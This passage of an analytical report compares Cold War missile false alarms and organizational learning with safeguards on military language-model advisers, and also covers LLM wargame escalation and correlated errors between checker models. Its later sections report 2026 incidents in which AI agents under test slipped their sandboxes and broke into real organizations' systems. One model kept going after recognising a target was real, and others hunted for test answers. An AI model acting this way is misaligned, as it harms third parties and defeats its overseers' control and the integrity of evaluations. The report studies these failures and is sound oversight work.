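Hawaii's officials could have known about the earlier cases. The GAO's *What Went Wrong* had explained in 1981 that NORAD's off-site test facility kept test data out of the operational system, and Sagan had published his book in 1993. But a state agency had little reason to look for advice on drills in an audit of military computer purchases. NORAD's solution was also hard to transfer, because a separate building for testing software has no obvious counterpart in an office where a supervisor plays a recording. Officials in Hawaii would have needed the more general lesson that a simulated attack should be recognizable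 as simulated everywhere it might reach.

The lesson of Hawaii's 2018 false alarm had a better chance of spreading, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) deals with every state and could pass on what Hawaii had learned. Congress asked how well FEMA oversaw the national system for sending public alerts, and the DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) made two recommendations for improving that oversight.

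### How organizations learn and forget

Researchers have measured learning and forgetting in industries with more failures to count. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. How well an organization learned also depended on its earlier experience and on the size of the failure.

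An organization could lose most of a lesson within one officer's career without a noticeable loss in any single year. If it kept 97 percent of the lesson from one year to the next, it would have about 60 percent left after the 17 years between Moorestown and the November 1979 alarm (0.97^17). If it kept 90 percent a year, it would have about 17 percent left. Both rates are invented for illustration.

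The space shuttle shows why the size of a failure matters. Within months of the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, a commission had reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Earlier flights had survived debris strikes, but those strikes led to no comparable investigation.

This research applies only loosely to false alarms. Officials mistook the false alarms for successes, which nobody does with a failed launch, so the military may have learned less from an alarm than a rocket builder learns from an explosion. The launch study was also not an experiment, and some organizations may have improved after a run of failures partly because their luck returned to normal.

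*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, examined accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had more varied causes later had fewer accidents, and specialized airlines benefited most. One plausible reason is that errors with varied causes are harder to blame on a single part or person. NORAD's serious alarms between 1978 and 1980 also had varied causes, which may help explain why its later repairs went well beyond the chip. But airlines had far more incidents to learn from, and the study cannot show how much a command would learn from four or five.

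*Failure is an option* (2024) notes that researchers have recently turned from studying why failures occur to studying whether and how organizations learn from them. It cites a 2018 review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues, who sorted the research by whether an organization has the opportunity, motivation and ability to learn. In the case of the separate test computer, NORAD had all three, but the people who controlled the money did not share its motivation.

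### Peer inspections after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry built an organization to preserve lessons and pass them on. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in March 1979. In response, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year.

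Joseph Rees described INPO's methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Inspection teams that included experienced staff from other plants visited each plant regularly, watched people work and graded what they saw. INPO kept the grades from the public but discussed them at private meetings of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant was badly run faced embarrassment in front of his peers. It also collected reports of mishaps and sent the important ones to every plant, so operators could learn from equipment failures elsewhere.

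The most important condition, which gives Rees's book its title, was the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. This gave each company a reason to care about the others' mistakes. A government regulator could also shut down a plant whose managers ignored the inspectors. Dozens of plants did similar work, so INPO could always find outsiders who understood what they were looking at.

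NORAD had few of these advantages. The only comparable warning center belonged to the Soviet Union, and no regulator could close Cheyenne Mountain until its managers improved. State emergency agencies are in a better position because there are fifty of them, they share a national alerting system, and a false alert in one state may make people elsewhere slower to take shelter from a real threat. They could also inspect one another's drills without revealing military secrets.

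Peer inspection has not prevented every serious lapse. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that boric acid had been leaking for years and had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water.

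## Safeguards on language-model advisers and how they could fail

Armed forces have begun to take advice from large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. A language-model adviser summarizes, assesses or recommends, and an official makes the decision. Most publicly known uses have little to do with missile warning, but an adviser that misread a crisis could also cause a false alarm, by writing a convincing but wrong assessment rather than reporting a false missile count. The safeguards on these advisers resemble NORAD's repairs, so Perrow and Sagan's critique suggests where they might fail.

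### What the Pentagon uses

The best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its roughly three million military and civilian staff. On 31 August 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to the platform alongside Google's Gemini, and by then 1.7 million people had used it (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). Use kept growing in September (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

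Staff use the platform for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that by July the platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents, which are models set up for a particular task. Officials also use it to write reports for lawmakers, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

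GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use its models for combat. The nearest public example of crisis work comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. During the war with Iran, its engineers built about 33 applications in two weeks inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining military data. One summarized State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. Another summarized the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken staff four to five hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes these figures from a single interview, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

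Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Commands that share one system can see the same picture of events, but a single fault could affect them all, which is known as a common-cause failure. They may also lose the differences between command posts that helped officers recognize false data in June 1980.

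The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that would help battalions make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF about a GAO report. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes Israeli and Ukrainian decision-support systems, but these recommend targets or combine sensor data and are not clearly language-model advisers.

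### What US law requires

Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main provision, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. The section's official heading, which appears in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, labels it a "Sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty.

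The provision protects the step after the president decides, so it does not cover the earlier step that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 threatened. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorization. On that reading, the president could receive a language model's assessment that an attack was probably under way, and the law would be satisfied as long as the president gave the order. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and executing the president's decision.

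The newer proposals also concentrate on the launch. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons (Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the annual defense bill. But Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version of that bill in protest over the Iran war (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*), and negotiations were still unfinished in mid-November (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

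### Normal accident theory and AI

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in his 2018 book *Army of None*. His cases included the Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre argued that a weapon able to fire by itself removes the slack that might let a person notice a mistake. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes him as warning about what happens when algorithms move faster than people can deliberate.

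Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, extended the argument beyond weapons in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He wrote that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, so errors can spread before anyone detects them. Jeffrey Ding's more recent article *Machine failing*, which Kahn and colleagues cite, traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software, a problem the GAO also found with NORAD's 427M computers.

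A language-model adviser is certainly complex in Perrow's sense, since nobody can fully trace why it wrote one sentence instead of another, but it is tightly coupled only in some uses. A planner with six weeks to finish an exercise order can reread the model's advice, discard it or ask a colleague. An officer with eight minutes to judge a missile warning has few such options, even with the same model.

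The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig also concluded from the false alarms of June 1980 that a human in the loop guarantees little. Operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers on a display even though their sensors showed no attack, and SAC sounded its klaxon again on 6 June despite the errors three days earlier. Podvig asked what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might have settled nothing if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

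Podvig may understate what people contributed in 1980, because officers rejected the false data every time. But he is right that the network made this possible by giving them something to compare the data with. He considered the network's design and the assumptions behind its procedures more important than whether its technology was old-fashioned or intelligent.

### Human approval

NORAD began to require its commander to release every outgoing warning. The corresponding safeguard for a language-model adviser is to have a human approve its advice. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* quotes OpenAI's head of government sales promising "meaningful human judgment" and accountability for high-stakes decisions. Perrow and Sagan would expect such approval to add little if the approver sees only what the adviser provides, or has stopped expecting errors.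 Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine "automation bias" and the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, "algorithm aversion."

Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for both mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own side. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

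In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against the guide that came with the task. Cadets made an error by following the AI system's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are shares of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model.

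The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust much more common than over-reliance. That count is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the advice merely confirmed a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Half of each cadet's ten rounds were easy, and about 44 percent of all rounds had AI advice, so there should have been about 519 easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44), close to the 516 the researchers analyzed.

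The low rate of over-reliance still supports the optimists, who expect training to help. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and worried more about its dangers. However, the experiment cannot show that their training caused the difference. It also made over-reliance harder than it would be in an office, because everyone had to choose an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who begins with a model's summary has no earlier judgment to compare it with, so asking officers to write down their own view first would be a simple precaution.

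Better advisers may also make their users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation. In the larger sample of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-rely on it than people who knew a lot. GenAI.mil probably has many users with only a little experience.

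Teaching people to distrust machines is only a partial remedy. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024). Their paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examines accidents with cars, airliners and air defenses, and recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training. Requiring a person to approve a model's advice does not give that person the means to tell good advice from bad, which they also need.

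### A second model as a checker

A second model could review the first one's answer, much as NORAD's new programs compared outgoing messages with incoming data. GenAI.mil already offers models from three companies. If the critique is right, models from different companies will still share errors, because their developers train them on similar text by similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public sets of multiple-choice answers. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the other set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42 percent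 and 13 percent.

Using models from different companies helped little. After the researchers allowed for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both models with better ones would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the checker to catch.

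These results give a rough value of 0.34 for β, the share of failures that come from a common cause. Among the 71 models, both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer in about 24 percent of the cases where at least one was wrong. Suppose each model errs with probability p, and both give the same wrong answer with probability q. Since they match on 60 percent of the questions both get wrong, both err with probability q/0.6, and at least one errs with probability 2p − q/0.6. Setting q to 24 percent of that last probability gives q ≈ 0.34p, so the second model would repeat about a third of the first one's errors.

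With β = 0.34 and p = 0.01, the redundancy formula, βp + ((1 − β)p)², gives about 0.0034. An error would get past both models about once in 290 answers, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The checker would still catch about two thirds of the first model's errors, and it would disagree with the first model on only about 1 percent of answers, few enough for a person to look at each one.

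The estimate has several weaknesses. It combines averages across many different pairs, and it assumes that a model will approve another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. Some matches are coincidences. If the models missed 30 percent of the questions, for example, correcting for chance would reduce β to about 0.29. A few correct answers may also have been counted as errors because the answer key was wrong.

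Two models can also choose the same wrong option because it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This correction is right for testing whether two models are unusually similar. But an officer who takes their agreement as confirmation would be misled whether it came from shared training data or from a plausible wrong answer.

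Other studies suggest that adding more models would not solve the problem. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. Even if each model had failed 80 percent of the questions independently, only about three questions would be expected to have been failed by all 37 (12,000 × 0.8^37). On one question, all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

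When language models make the same error, their stated or apparent confidence may not reveal it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions and finds that they were often confident in the errors they shared. This is weak evidence because one main comparison used only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

A checker that is not a language model would probably be more independent. For instance, an ordinary program could compare every date and quantity in a summary with the original records. It would not judge whether the conclusion was sensible, but a plausible wrong conclusion would not affect its checks.

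### Access to the sources

In 1980 SAC began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. The equivalent for a language-model adviser is a link from each claim to its source document. Gemini on GenAI.mil looks up material before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and the Pentagon presented this as a protection against invented facts. But BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried about Gemini's use of stored Google search results. Even an accurate summary can repeat errors from the page it summarizes.

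The more ordinary failure is that nobody opens the links. Transportation Command's 15-second summary saves hours only if the commander does not repeat the work. Suppose a summary relies on 40 cables and misreports one. An officer who opens four at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the error. Checking the most alarming claims first would improve the odds but would not reveal an important cable that the model left out. Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission either, because their participants always received advice before they could change an answer.

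Some people do not look at easily available evidence that contradicts the machine, while others see it and follow the machine anyway. Requiring officers to open links to an adviser's sources might help with the first problem, but not with the second. SAC's crews started their engines on 6 June although their command had direct satellite data, and the remedy was to change the duty officer's instructions. A command that wants officers to check an adviser's sources should likewise tell them what to do when the sources and the summary disagree.

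### Testing before release

NORAD's separate test facility is comparable to testing a model before staff can use it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 includes "digital sandboxes", or isolated test environments, and a framework for assessing AI models, according to the legal research group LawAI. A former official told reporters that GenAI.mil models also need security testing that involves the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. Security tests check for problems such as leaks and break-ins, so a model could pass them and still give terrible advice.

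Urgency can shorten even these tests. Engineers at Transportation Command had 24 hours to deliver the first version of each tool, which they improved as operators used it. About half the tools were still in service months later. Building quickly may have been reasonable in a war, but it meant testing the tools in live operations, much as NORAD ran tests on its live computers in 1979. According to Edwards, the Pentagon is also trying out AI agents on some of the paperwork for authorizing new software. If similar models helped approve one another, they could miss a weakness they shared.

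Telling people that a system has been tested can also make them trust it more. In the West Point experiment, half the recommendations were labeled as coming from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training", and the other half as coming from one still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for the first and 4.6 percent for the second, although the label had no bearing on the accuracy of the advice. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the test resembled the real task. If it didn't, the label raises people's confidence in a system that is no safer.

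Crisis wargames show how hard it is to design a representative test. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries, eight at a time, and found that the models tended to escalate. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are now old.

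Payne tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated nuclear crises that lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player who had made the choice knew this was an accident.

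| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, always through a simulated accident |

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most important result for testing is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of those games.

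The numbers do not show how these models would behave as advisers. Payne cast them as rival leaders in a contest that one side had to win, and a model that plays a ruthless leader might still give a president moderate advice. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Researchers are now building standard tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation. A test for advisers would also need deadlines, false reports and an official who has to act on the answer.

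### Logging and version control

NORAD could reproduce its fault on 6 June 1980 because it restored its computers to their earlier configuration. To reproduce a bad answer from a language-model adviser, investigators would need the exact model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the user's question. Even then they might fail, because a language model's output is usually partly random, and the same question can produce a bad answer once and a good one the next time. Engineers had a similar problem with NORAD's suspect chip, which they could not make fail again.

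Version control will be difficult with more than 100,000 custom agents, each with its own setup. If someone replaced the underlying model, thousands of agents might change on the same day without their users noticing. In the 1980s the Air Force lost track of the specifications for a single communications system. Pentagon officials know this needs attention. An order of 27 October 2026 for a study of commercial AI on classified networks asks for recommendations on "AI model management", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

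Sagan would expect organizations to keep the logs but restrict who can learn from them. According to Lawfare, the fiscal 2026 defense act requires each intelligence agency to track qualities of its AI such as effectiveness and safety. But OpenAI has said that data on GenAI.mil stay in government systems and are not used to train its public models. This protects secrets but means that OpenAI may not hear about an error unless the government reports it.

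Security rules could make sharing harder still. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an industry executive gives the example of a model that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into a list of the units most likely to have problems. No single record contains that list, and it may be more sensitive than any of them. A log of such answers would be valuable to an enemy, so commands will have a legitimate reason to withhold it from outsiders, and those that would rather not share it anyway could use the same reason as an excuse.

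### Time to think and room to test

Defenders of these advisers have two good replies to the critique. The first is that most advice is slow, so the coupling is loose. For example, several people will read an operations order before anyone acts on it. Most work on GenAI.mil fits this description well.

It describes the war with Iran less well. The official from Transportation Command wanted his staff to work "at the speed of war", and Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes, where it had previously taken hours or days. A commander can use the time saved to check the advice or to act sooner. Warning satellites gave nuclear planners the same choice.

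The other reply is that developers can test a model thousands of times, whereas NORAD had to wait for its computers to fail. A command would have to go about 30 years without a serious alarm to show that such alarms happen less than once a decade. If a model handled 3,000 simulated crises without a serious error, its developer could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about 0.1 percent (3/3,000), and the test could be run in days.

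The calculation holds only if real crises resemble the simulated ones, and GPT-5.2's change under a deadline shows how much one feature missing from a simulation can matter. The calculation also applies to only one version of one model, so the developer would have to repeat the test after an update. The test is easy to repeat, which is an advantage over 1980, especially if someone other than the developer writes the scenarios and keeps them secret.

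### Advice that no sensor can contradict

NORAD's record is an imperfect guide to language-model advisers because officers could check its false alarms against other evidence. A display showed 200 missiles, the satellites and radars showed none, and within half an hour everyone would have known for certain whether the attack was real. No radar can disprove a language model's assessment that a rival government is preparing for war. Intelligence officers may disagree with the assessment, but they have to interpret the same ambiguous reports.

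The mistake may not become clear later either. If a president raised the alert level on such advice and no attack followed, officials could believe that the alert had deterred one. If the rival raised its own alert in response, the advice would look correct. The people who used the adviser would then not record a false alarm, so the later steps of learning could not begin.

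## How AI developers and governments have handled incidents so far

The companies that build language-model advisers had several serious accidents in 2026. During tests and training, AI agents, which are models that can act on computers as well as write, broke into the systems of real organizations. None of these accidents involved bad advice, but how companies and governments handled them gives some idea of how they would respond if an adviser failed.

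### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to hack into the computers of fictional companies. Anthropic ran them with Irregular, a firm that builds such tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and the models entered the systems of three real organizations. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during misconfigured tests. Google disclosed its case only after a press report. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article, dates the Google case to May and calls it the first of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April.

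In July, OpenAI models taking a security test got around the controls that kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to help them pass the test.

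In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent assigned to study medical spending failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute on 19 June. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament by a minister, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

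| | Anthropic's tests | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | From April | July | 19 June |
| Discovery by the developer | 24 July | By 21 July | By 12 August |
| Disclosure | To victims from 27 July, to the public on 30 July | To the public on 21 July, with full reports on 26 August | To an Australian agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
| Investigators | Anthropic and Irregular, with a review by METR planned | OpenAI, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI and Australian agencies |
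| Changes | Security tests stopped; more monitoring and stricter checks on vendors planned | Network limits, monitoring, model training and central incident response planned | Minister asked for the data to move off the old portal; government accepted 18 recommendations |
| Similar failures | Three separate incidents before anyone noticed one | Came after warning signs in May and the Medicare entry in June | Hugging Face attack followed within weeks |

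### Records that nobody had read

NORAD kept no log of the false data its own equipment sent out. The AI companies had detailed records of what their models did, but nobody noticed the important parts for weeks or months. Anthropic began reviewing old test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It searched 141,006 runs and found six that had gone wrong. OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the Medicare entry by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

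The Hugging Face attack prompted both OpenAI and Anthropic to start looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered its responsibility for the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began its own review two days later. The review that uncovered the Medicare entry also came after the attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. American nuclear plants built an institute to spread lessons among themselves in this way, and high reliability researchers would count it in their favor that Anthropic learned from a competitor so quickly.

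Earlier warnings at OpenAI had much less effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this behavior emerged in May. The Medicare entry was another missed warning. Anyone who had read the record of that run in June would have had more than two weeks to respond before the events that led to the attack. NORAD's engineers, by contrast, were already investigating the brief false alarm of 28 May 1980 when more alarms came that June.

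The victims did not reliably notice the attacks either. Hugging Face did, but the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed theirs, and neither had the Australian government. Unlike a quiet computer intrusion, a false alarm at NORAD attracted attention immediately because it put missiles on a screen.

### From discovery to disclosure

Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations three days after finding the incidents, and published its account three days after that. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, about a week after it happened, and published its full report on 26 August, a little over six weeks after the attack. By comparison, Hart and Goldwater took about four months to report on the alarms of June 1980.

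The Medicare case took much longer. Of the 97 days between the entry and the public announcement, OpenAI took 54 to document the entry and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took 14 to tell the public. OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, in a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Carter had read a fact sheet about the alarm of 3 June 1980 within two days.

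Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said investigators would examine why the government had not itself detected the entry. On 29 September, OpenAI apologized and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

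Sagan expects organizations to disclose what they cannot hide. Google's case fits this best, since a press report came before its disclosure. Anthropic's fits worst, because it told organizations about break-ins they had not noticed. But silence would have been risky for Anthropic, because its rival had just admitted to something worse and one of the victims might have traced the attack later.

OpenAI handled corrections better than the Pentagon did in 1979. It added dated updates to its first statement, including one about its models' use of accounts on outside services. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends this practice because a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew at each point. By contrast, the Pentagon's story of the wrong training tape was still repeated after the investigation.

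### How much outsiders could see

The research organizations METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates exclude the warning signs in May and the Medicare entry in June, so outsiders could not independently check the period in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack. OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed the warning signs, which suggests that it was not simply trying to hide them.

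Congress had more power over NORAD. Its auditors did not need NORAD's invitation, and committees could hold public hearings. A committee chairman had set the auditors' main question, so their scope was also limited, but he did not run NORAD. Anthropic's plan is more open than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because METR is to have access to all the transcripts, but the plan still depends on Anthropic's consent.

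The Australian government allowed less scrutiny than either company. Services Australia helped run the official review of its own failure, along with the prime minister's department and four other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security as the reason. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the unpublished report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". His claim is hard to reconcile with those protections' failure to detect the break-in for almost three months, and nobody outside the government can check what the report says about it.

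Parliament obtained the emails at a senator's request on 23 November, five months after the break-in. By contrast, some of the White House papers on NORAD's alarms took more than thirty years to become public.

### How deep the explanations went

Anthropic's explanation covers the faulty connection, the design of the tests and the management of a contractor. The company writes that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. NORAD did not produce an explanation covering both a faulty part and the system's design until August 1980, and no official account listed management as a cause. However, Anthropic does not explain why nobody had noticed the April incidents by July. The reasons might include staffing or pressure to release models, which are harder to discuss than a connection left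 open by mistake.

Anthropic also judged its own models fairly generously. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault was mostly in the test setup rather than in the models' aims. This is reasonable for the model that stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for the oldest of the three models, which recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest model had behaved best, but warned that three incidents in different circumstances were not a controlled comparison. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

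Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulated ones, the opposite of the mistake at NORAD in 1979 and in Hawaii in 2018, when staff took exercises for real attacks. One Claude model wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic had labeled the exercise as a simulation, but the label was wrong, so preventing the mistake required someone to check the internet connection itself.

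### Repairs to the tests

Anthropic writes that the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Both companies had removed or reduced such protections during tests to measure what the models could do. NORAD got into trouble by testing on its live system, while the AI companies tested away from their products, in environments with fewer protections and an unintended way out.

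Anthropic's repair is an example of double-loop learning because the company questioned an assumption as well as closing a connection. Its staff had treated a test with only fictional targets as low-risk, and the company now wants such tests to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also lists organizational changes and a temporary halt in training. OpenAI's plan includes limits on network access, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central team process for responding to incidents.

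Anthropic would need roughly 242,000 further test runs without an incident to show, at the 5 percent level, that its repairs had worked. If the incident rate had not changed, the chance that all three incidents would fall in the first 141,006 of N runs would be (141,006/N)^3, which drops to 5 percent when N is about 383,000. A company that tests on this scale can collect such evidence much faster than NORAD could, provided somebody reads the transcripts. But each new model may behave differently, which makes the earlier runs weaker evidence.

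### What break-ins can show about advice

The break-ins provide little evidence about how often a language-model adviser would mislead an official. They happened in tests and training, mostly with reduced safeguards, and the harm came from the agents' actions rather than from anyone's beliefs. They also left traces on other people's computers, so a victim or later reviewer could work out what had happened, whereas a mistaken assessment of a rival's intentions leaves no such evidence.

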